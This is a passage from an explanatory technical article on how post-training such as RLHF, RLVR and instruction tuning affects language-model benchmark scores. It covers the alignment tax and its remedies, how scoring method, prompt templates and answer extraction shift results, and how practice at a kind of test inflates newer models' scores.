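Here $J_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the usual reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second part is the old pretraining objective, in which $z$ is a piece of ordinary text from GPT-3's training data and $\gamma$ sets how much that text counts. Each update works as follows:

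1. As in ordinary RLHF, PPO works out how to adjust each parameter so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This set of adjustments is a gradient.
2. The training program draws ordinary text from the pretraining data, eight examples for every response, and works out a second gradient that would make this text more probable.
3. It multiplies the second gradient by $\gamma$, which the researchers set at 27.8, adds it to the first and updates the model with the sum.

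Suppose a parameter helps the model both to please the raters and to translate French. If the reward gradient would change it in a way that makes the model worse at predicting French text, the gradient from predicting ordinary text counteracts that change, and the parameter moves less or not at all. The reward gradient can still change parameters that matter little for predicting ordinary text.

The method doubled the training time, but contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, increasing $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they raised $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. This makes sense because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so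 it gives little protection to abilities that those prompts seldom use.

PPO-ptx did not completely remove the alignment tax. In zero-shot testing, the largest model scored 4.5 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 12.3 below on DROP and 4.6 below on translation. With worked examples in the prompt, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 but was still 1.9 points below on DROP and 3.2 below on translation. It scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag in both settings. Training the smallest model for twice as long lowered its SQuADv2 and DROP scores from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

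Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked benchmark scores while training OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They used a simpler method than PPO, repeatedly having the model write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell, so whether they showed a gain or a loss depended on when training stopped.

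Lin and colleagues measured the tax from the instruction-tuned model, so their losses exclude any that instruction tuning had already caused. They compared several remedies, including stopping early and penalising large changes to the parameters. All of them reduced the tax at some cost in reward. The best trade-off came from averaging each parameter's value before RLHF with its value afterwards:

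$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF, $\theta$ is the model after it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. This method beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They suggest that their sample, about 0.01% of the original pretraining data, was too small to protect everything the model had learned from that data.

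### Larger models and the alignment tax

At about the same time as the InstructGPT study, Anthropic found that the effect of RLHF on test scores depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved in zero-shot testing and did about as well as before in few-shot testing.

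In InstructGPT's figures, by contrast, larger models lost more. RLHF without the pretraining text lowered zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 6.6 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 11.2 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 20.6 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The corresponding losses on DROP were 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points. After RLHF the three models had similar scores on each test, so the largest model lost most partly because it had started with the highest scores.

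The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different tests. Anthropic used mostly multiple-choice tests, while InstructGPT's biggest losses came on tests where a program compares the wording of the model's answer with a reference. A model that gives wordier answers can score lower on the second kind without having lost any knowledge. The training data also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show how much model size matters.

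### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

In 2023, OpenAI reported how a much stronger model, GPT-4, scored on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's capability.

Scores rose on 13 individual exams and fell on 15. The table shows some of the exams whose scores changed most, along with MKSAP, a medical knowledge test with by far the most questions.

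| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in points | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 | +3 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 | +4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 | −4 |
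| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 | −4 |
| MKSAP (medicine) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 | about −35 |

Most of the exams are too short to establish that RLHF improves performance in chemistry and harms it in economics. The 13-point fall in microeconomics amounts to four questions. Even if those were the only four answers that changed between right and wrong, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Across 28 exams, chance should produce a few changes of that size.

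The fall on MKSAP is the smallest change in the table but the best supported. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, it is about 1.75 times its standard error, compared with about 1.4 for microeconomics and 1.5 for AP Chemistry. None of the seven changes reaches 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. This calculation is rough because both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the true error smaller. A more exact calculation would require both models' answers to each question.

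The average gives a 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as MKSAP. Weighting every question equally turns the 0.3-point rise into a fall of about 0.2 points, but the overall change is close to zero either way.

This result is limited evidence about RLHF in general. First, OpenAI gave both models worked examples with explanations, so the base model could see what it was supposed to do. OpenAI also left out essays and other written answers, because its way of collecting them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. Second, keeping the average stable seems to have taken work. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's remark, made when it announced GPT-4, that RLHF does not improve exam performance and "without active effort, it actually degrades it". OpenAI's report does not describe its training method, so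 outsiders do not know what the effort was. The comparison also covers only accuracy, and GPT-4's calibration got worse.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers were also using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a kind of post-training in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised tuning under unusually controlled conditions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies during training and gave the copies different kinds of post-training on the same mathematics problems.

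Supervised tuning used written solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The researchers tested the resulting models on six general benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. Supervised tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

Supervised tuning lowered the general scores whether the training data had one solution to each problem or about 23, so more varied examples did not prevent the loss. A later round of reinforcement learning did not reverse it either, and every recipe with a separate supervised stage ended up 5 to 8 points down. Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that calculated a supervised update and a reinforcement learning update from the same parameters at every step, then applied the average of the two. That model kept its general scores. The method resembles PPO-ptx, which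 also combines two training signals within each update. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning half keeps the model close to what it could already do.

Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems, from about 2% to about 18% for a copy of the model trained on only 4 billion tokens. It was less effective than supervised tuning on harder competition problems, unless the researchers added more mathematics to pretraining. A developer who wants to avoid the tax may therefore have to accept smaller gains on difficult problems.

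*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that ordinary supervised tuning severely lowered scores on tests outside the training material, including MMLU and GSM8K. Scores fell less with a modified version that limits how far each update can move the model, as PPO does. The supervised data in that experiment concerned human preferences rather than mathematics, so Bansal and colleagues' similar finding is probably not peculiar to their dataset.

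The effects of alignment training still vary from model to model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting the strength of alignment and compares scores at two settings.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, weaker | Llama 3.1 8B, stronger | Qwen2.5 7B, weaker | Qwen2.5 7B, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
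| TruthfulQA | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost 16.7 points on GSM8K. The two models are about the same size and had the same kind of alignment training, so neither factor explains the difference. Qwen started with a much higher score in mathematics and had more to lose, as the largest InstructGPT model did on DROP. TruthfulQA scores rose for both models, probably because the reward favoured honest answers.

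Safety training has also caused losses in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one such model on two safety datasets. The dataset that improved safety more also did more harm to the model's general ability. The survey defines the "safety tax" as something that fine-tuning for safety "will inevitably" cause. "Inevitably" is too strong for post-training as a whole, since Llama's MMLU score and GPT-4's exam average stayed where they were.

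There is also some evidence that post-training can improve factual recall, although earlier work had mostly found losses from RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* reports that reasoning models beat their base models when the knowledge has a structure they can search step by step. This suggests that the tax may not apply equally to all kinds of recall, and that training may help with questions that require a systematic search even if it does not help with simple factual ones.

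### Which conditions predict a gain or a loss

Similarity between the training data and the test is the best predictor of whether post-training will raise or lower a benchmark score, and is more useful than knowing which training method was used. Instruction tuning on many academic tasks tends to raise scores on other academic tasks, especially when the prompt contains only an instruction. Training on narrow data, such as mathematics solutions or customers' requests in English, can weaken unrelated abilities. Instruction tuning can do little to raise scores on tests that resemble pretraining, such as finishing a paragraph. Similarity does not show whether a higher score reflects new ability or practice with that kind of task.

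The training method affects scores mainly through how well it protects existing abilities. Despite the 2026 results, reinforcement learning can harm those abilities more than supervised tuning does. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning without pretraining text left SQuADv2 and translation scores lower than instruction tuning alone did. However, Bansal and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, whereas InstructGPT's reward model favoured responses that contractors liked, which put more pressure on the model to change how it wrote. A developer can expect smaller losses after mixing in pretraining text, limiting each update or averaging the old and new parameters, and larger losses after longer training without these measures.

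Model size is a weaker predictor of whether scores rise or fall. Small models lost more in the FLAN and Anthropic experiments, but T0 gained at 11 billion parameters and InstructGPT's largest model lost the most. A high starting score is also a warning sign, because the score can drop further. Most of the controlled experiments used small models. The largest model Bansal and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters, and they say researchers still need to find out whether their results hold for the largest models.

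## How does the way a test is given change the score?

Changing the testing procedure can move the same model's score by a few points or by more than eighty. It can also determine whether a base model or its post-trained version scores higher, because the two respond to questions differently. A base model continues the text it is given, so testers usually compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or give it worked examples to continue. A post-trained model replies to the question, so testers can read its answer. Lambert notes that scoring by probability is more common in pretraining evaluation, while scoring the written answer is standard after post-training. The measured size of an alignment tax therefore depends partly on how testers scored each version.

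### Three ways to mark one question

A multiple-choice test might include the question "What is the least common multiple of 4 and 10?", with the options A. 14, B. 20, C. 40 and D. 60. The right answer is B.

A tester can compare the full answers. The model sees only the question, and the tester calculates how probable it finds "14", "20", "40" and "60" as continuations. Longer answers start at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

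$$s(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the tokens of answer $a$. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.3 and another has two tokens with probability 0.5 each. Summing the log probabilities gives −1.20 for the short answer and −1.39 for the long one, so the short answer scores higher. Averaging them over tokens changes only the long answer's score, to −0.69, which is now the higher of the two.

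The tester can instead list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities the model gives to their letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3 on MMLU. This always produces a choice, even if the model was about to write something else. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 1% to A and 3% to B. Rescaling these to total 100% gives 25% and 75%, which ignores the 96% the model assigned to other tokens.

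Finally, the tester can let the model write a reply and have a program or a second model find the choice in it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, print one tuned model's reply to this question. It begins with "Sure!", gives the least common multiple as 40 and picks C. The model's preference among the four letters may have been quite different just before it wrote "Sure!".

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for comparing probabilities because no program has to search a chatty reply for the answer, and the same test gives the same score every time. With a tuned model, though, these advantages matter little unless the answer starts at the point where the tester compares the probabilities.

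### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six tuned models the MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. For each question, they recorded the most probable letter at the first token, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the answer it gave.

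| Model | Questions where the two choices differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

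The smallest Llama model chose different answers under the two methods on more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy differed by only 6 points. On many of those questions both answers must have been wrong, and on others a correct answer under one method offset a correct answer under the other. Similar accuracy under two methods is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

The follow-up, *Look at the Text*, reports a larger gap. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers. It usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter came after the first token. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options and found that written answers changed less often than first-token choices for three of four models, and equally often for Mistral. These results from tuned models are evidence against the argument in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*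 that comparing probabilities reduces the influence of option order.

Later tests show that scoring by probability can work for a tuned model if the prompt suits the method. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers and 75.8% when Verma compared the probabilities of the choices after a plain prompt with five worked examples. It scored only 21.1%, worse than guessing, when Verma compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of a chat reply. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B, so no single correction would fix such scores.

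*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the scoring method determines which of two models scores higher. On RedSage-Bench, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test, Gemma 4 led Qwen3.6 by 27 points (86.6% to 59.2%) when scored by answer probabilities, but trailed by 40 (45.7% to 85.9%) when scored by written answers.

### Chat templates

A chat template is fixed text that software wraps around each message to mark where the user's and the model's turns begin. Post-trained models have been trained with a particular template, while a base model may not have been trained with any.

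Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, put the same competition mathematics problems to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in four ways:

| Prompt | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 69.0% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 61.6% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 50.6% |
| A template written for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0% |

The last template describes a conversation with an assistant that puts its reasoning and its answer inside tags. Because the model can solve 69% of the problems, its score of zero with this template reflects a mismatch between model and prompt rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

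The same template helped other base models. Liu and colleagues gave six base models questions without a template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer rather than continue the text. It answered more often with the template. The Qwen2.5 models always answered, even without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer text in pretraining. If so, two models both called "base" can differ greatly in how much of this text they were trained on.

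A model's own template isn't always the best choice either. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) left it out after finding that it lowered accuracy on all six models.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples show a base model that an answer should come next and what it should look like. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show an ability it already has. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the base Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20 to 54 points and closed much of its gap to the tuned version. Even with the examples, at most 22% of the base model's answers used the numbered steps that the experiment needed.

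OpenAI has moved away from using worked examples to test tuned models. In the notes to *simple evals*, its public testing code, it calls them "carryovers from evaluating base models". It prefers a plain instruction that lets the model reason before it answers, which it says is closer to realistic use. This is a good way to measure how a chat model will serve its users, but a base model tested this way may fail because it has no examples to show it what to do.

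The examples in a prompt can also change a model's answers. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. In *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token answer was C on about 85% of survey questions when the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32% under a plain instruction.

### Refusals, cut-offs and answer extraction

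When a test scores the written answer, a model can also lose marks by refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero when they graded its text. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters would have recorded a choice for every question. The zero doesn't measure what the model knows, but it does reflect what a user would have experienced.

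Testers also limit how much a model may write. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024. Almost all of the difference came from solutions that the limit cut off before the final answer.

A stopping rule can have the same effect. RedSage-Bench's official code ends an answer at the first line break, which keeps a base model from continuing into a new question. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and it produced a line break during that reasoning, so the code cut it off before it gave an answer. When Berriche and colleagues removed the rule, gave the model enough room to finish and discarded the reasoning before looking for the answer, its score rose by 85.9 points.

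Once the text is complete, a program still has to find the answer. Verma took one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K solutions and applied three extraction rules:

- Taking the last number in the text gave 90.4%.
- Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%.
- Looking for phrases such as "answer is", or for a closing equation, gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

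The score also depends on how a benchmark counts answers that the scoring program can't read. On one cybersecurity task, the program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so the score was 100%. Counting them as wrong would make it 0.2%.

Berriche and colleagues then tested ten models on eight benchmarks using one standard procedure. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Several of the procedure's settings have reasonable alternatives, so the researchers do not present it as the correct one.

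### Base models ahead on mathematics

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem, and the paper reported pass@20.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the usual estimate for a problem with $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct:

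$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. When $n$ and $k$ are both 20, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that is right on one attempt in ten would solve the problem 88% of the time.

These are the pass@20 scores on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
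|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without worked examples, the base model outscored the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by 32.7 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, the Llama 3 70B gap shrank to 3.9 points, and the base and tuned models each scored higher in four pairs. The tuned models could evidently do the mathematics, but something about the zero-shot test lowered their scores.

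The main weakness of the comparison is that the base and tuned models' attempts were generated differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most probable opening tokens and let the model continue from each, which guarantees 20 different beginnings. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At temperature $\tau$, a token with probability $p$ is chosen in proportion to $p^{1/\tau}$. At 0.05 the exponent is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one is chosen about once in 3,300 draws. The tuned models' 20 attempts may therefore often have been nearly identical.

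*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned Gemma 4 31B put a probability of 0.995 on a single opening token for GSM8K problems, yet was almost as accurate when the researchers forced it to start with less likely ones. The base version's accuracy fell from 70% with its most likely opening token to 55% with its twentieth most likely. Varying the opening token would probably have given tuned models 20 different attempts that were still competent.

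The answer formats differed too. Tuned models had to write their whole solution in JSON, a format meant for programs. Base models could write freely, and a small helper model picked out the answer. As a rough check on the result, the tuned Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on GSM8K with a single attempt in Verma's run, but 67.9% with 20 attempts in Munjal and colleagues' zero-shot test. The prompts may have differed, but 19 extra attempts wouldn't lower the score by 25 points.

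On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the choice of grader changed the gap between base and tuned models. The base Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under the standard grader, 88.8% to 78.0%, but by only 0.8 points under another grader, Math-Verify. With the same change of grader, Kimi K2's tuned version went from 0.4 points ahead of its base version to 0.4 behind. Neither grader is fully reliable. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model wrote the fraction with a different typesetting command, and both graders rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

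Worked examples did not close the gap on every test. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, base models led in six of eight pairs without examples and in seven with one example. The two largest leads without examples, those of the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, may be unreliable. The published table gives these two unrelated models identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

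Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claim about instruction tuning, and they leave comparing the models under identical sampling for later work. Their results provide little evidence that tuning made the models worse at mathematics. They are good evidence that large base models can already reach correct answers to such problems, which also matters in the debate over what reinforcement learning adds.

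### Base models far behind on written analysis

Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, found the opposite with 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. In one question, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and someone replies, "Drop the lore man". The model has to explain that this could mean either "tell me" or "leave it out". Experts marked every response from 0 to 2 against an ideal answer.

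On the 222 questions used for the main comparisons, DeepSeek V3 Base scored 2.7% of the available marks and the post-trained V3 scored 40.5%. Ministral 3 14B Base scored 2.5% and its instruction-tuned version scored 34.9%. Blank responses counted as zero, and the Ministral base model left 22 of the 236 questions blank. The blanks don't explain the gap, because both base models still scored only 2.9% when Foster and colleagues kept just the questions that every model had answered. In a second run with reworded questions and a model judge, the base models answered every question and scored about 8%.

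This test clearly favoured post-trained models, just as Munjal and colleagues' zero-shot test clearly favoured base models. Each model received one question at a time, with no worked example of a linguistic analysis to continue. The base models also had shorter output limits, and the graders could see which model had written each response. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such differences limit how much of the gap they can attribute to training. They also cite Hu and Levy (2023), who found that models' probabilities distinguished good from bad grammar more reliably than their answers to direct questions did. A base model may therefore have more of the relevant knowledge than the 2.7% figure suggests.

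The two results are compatible, even though DeepSeek's base models appear near the top of one and the bottom of the other. In the mathematics test, a helper model searched 20 attempts, and one correct number was enough. In LALA, the whole response had to work as an explanation at the first attempt. The LALA gap matters more when choosing a model to answer questions, because users see the response and not the probabilities behind it. Testing whether post-training created or destroyed an ability requires a different experiment, in which the base and post-trained versions both get worked examples, the same sampling method and the same limit on response length.

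## How much of a higher score is practice at the kind of test?

Even when two models are tested with the same prompt, sampling method and length limit, one may score higher because it was trained on similar questions. Among open base models trained between 2021 and mid-2024, such training accounts for nearly all of the lead that newer models had on MMLU and GSM8K over older models with the same training compute. Evidence on models tuned for mathematics suggests a similar effect, but most of it comes from one model family.

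### Seen questions, practised tasks and ability

A model might score well on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems because its training data included the test problems and their answers. It might instead have trained on thousands of other word problems whose solutions put the final number where the grading script expects it. Or it might be able to work out quantities from any description, even an unfamiliar one such as a customer's complaint about a bill.

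Researchers call leaked test questions contamination and treat them as a fault. Practice at the kind of task and answer format a benchmark uses is harder to classify. Task familiarity means how much of this practice a model's training included. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) regards such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Practising word problems can also teach arithmetic, so familiarity and ability overlap.

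An earlier paper, *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024), used dates to look for practice. It tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and compared them with a baseline that always gives the most common label. The models beat this baseline more often on datasets released before their training text was collected than on later ones. This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't measure how much practice raises scores. Alpaca, a tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, had eight examples of a film-review task in its tuning data, and it did 14.6% better than Llama on that task. But it did 24.2% better on another dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples.

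### Giving 56 models the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model a large amount of the same practice and checked whether the differences between models remained. This meant they didn't have to find out what each model had already practised.

They first tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023 because around then developers' reports began to describe practices that could prepare a model for tests. The developers of Qwen and some other models had included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had chosen their pretraining text partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

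Newer models often had more computation behind them, so a plain comparison of averages would be unfair. The researchers fitted this formula instead:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
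- $c_e$ is the point, on the logarithmic scale, below which models do no better than guessing.
- $\alpha$ is how quickly accuracy rises beyond that point.
- $r$ is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest.
- $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models once the formula has accounted for computation.
- $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

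The predicted scores of an older and a newer model with equal computation differ only in the $\theta N$ term, so the difference between them is $\theta$. This difference was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then tuned all 56 models. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. After this, the gap was about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. On MMLU the older models were slightly ahead. They had gained far more from the tuning than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar practice.

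The tuning settings might have suited older models better. To check this on MMLU, the researchers tried five learning rates for each newer model and used its highest score, while keeping the older models' original settings. The newer models still led by only half a point.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, tuning copies of older models on the practice data and comparing the copies with the originals. The tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led by. When the researchers tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

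The result is less certain for GSM8K than for MMLU. A related analysis in the same paper gives the remaining lead a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The data are still compatible with a true lead of about six points on GSM8K, much less than 19 points.

The MMLU practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which would teach a model little about professional law or medicine, so it must have helped mainly by showing models how to answer such a test. But the GSM8K practice set, with 600,000 solved problems, could well teach a model some mathematics. The GSM8K experiment therefore shows that ordinary practice data can close the gap, but not that the older models could already solve the problems.

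These results are consistent with models continuing to improve, because the comparison holds computation constant while developers kept using more of it. Training smaller models on more text also had practical benefits. The researchers found that Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but costs much more to run.

### The same questions in two formats

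Leaked test questions could also explain why newer models did better on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation on HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The standard procedure for both compares the probabilities a model assigns to each full answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead on either test.

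When the researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in the original format too. Tuning every model on the MMLU practice set reduced the gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points, even though that set was not designed for either test.

Conversely, when the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU and compared the probabilities of full answers, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. They conclude that the newer models scored higher largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they knew more. Some of that skill may be useful, since comparing stated alternatives is a real task, but the experiment cannot separate skill at comparing answers from simply learning to answer with a letter.

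Unfamiliarity with a kind of test can hide nearly all of a model's knowledge. The Pythia models, which had trained on curated text with little resembling a test, scored no better than guessing on MMLU, whatever their size. After tuning on practice examples, their scores rose with pretraining computation much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did. Older models needed about $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining to start beating guessing without tuning, but only about $6 \times 10^{20}$ after tuning on 64,000 practice examples. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in large models partly because smaller ones were unfamiliar with the test.

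### Newer tests and chat models

A new or protected benchmark may still have this problem. In 2024, the company Hugging Face rebuilt its public leaderboard around harder tests, partly because of worries about contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran five of these tests on the same base models, before and after the tuning described above. They also repeated the original experiment on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

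| Models | Test | Gap before equal tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Base | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Base | BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Base | MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Base | MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Instruction-tuned and chat | MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Instruction-tuned and chat | GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

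Keeping test questions secret does not prevent practice at that kind of test. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, yet newer models scored higher on it than older ones until all the models had practised.

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH remained significant after tuning. This may reflect real progress, or the practice data may have matched these tests poorly. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro down to four options, tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. An adjusted score therefore depends on how well the practice data matches the test, and a gap that remains after tuning doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in ability.

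The results for chat models are surprising because one might expect instruction tuning to have already made every model familiar with tests. The paper's explanation matches Lambert's account that developers competed mainly on chat at first and only later used post-training to raise benchmark scores. If so, some of the later models' advantage came from this change of aim.

### Near-copies of test questions

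Seeing a test question and practising the task are no longer distinct when the training data contains the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such near-duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for text similar in meaning to test questions, then had a language model judge the closest matches.

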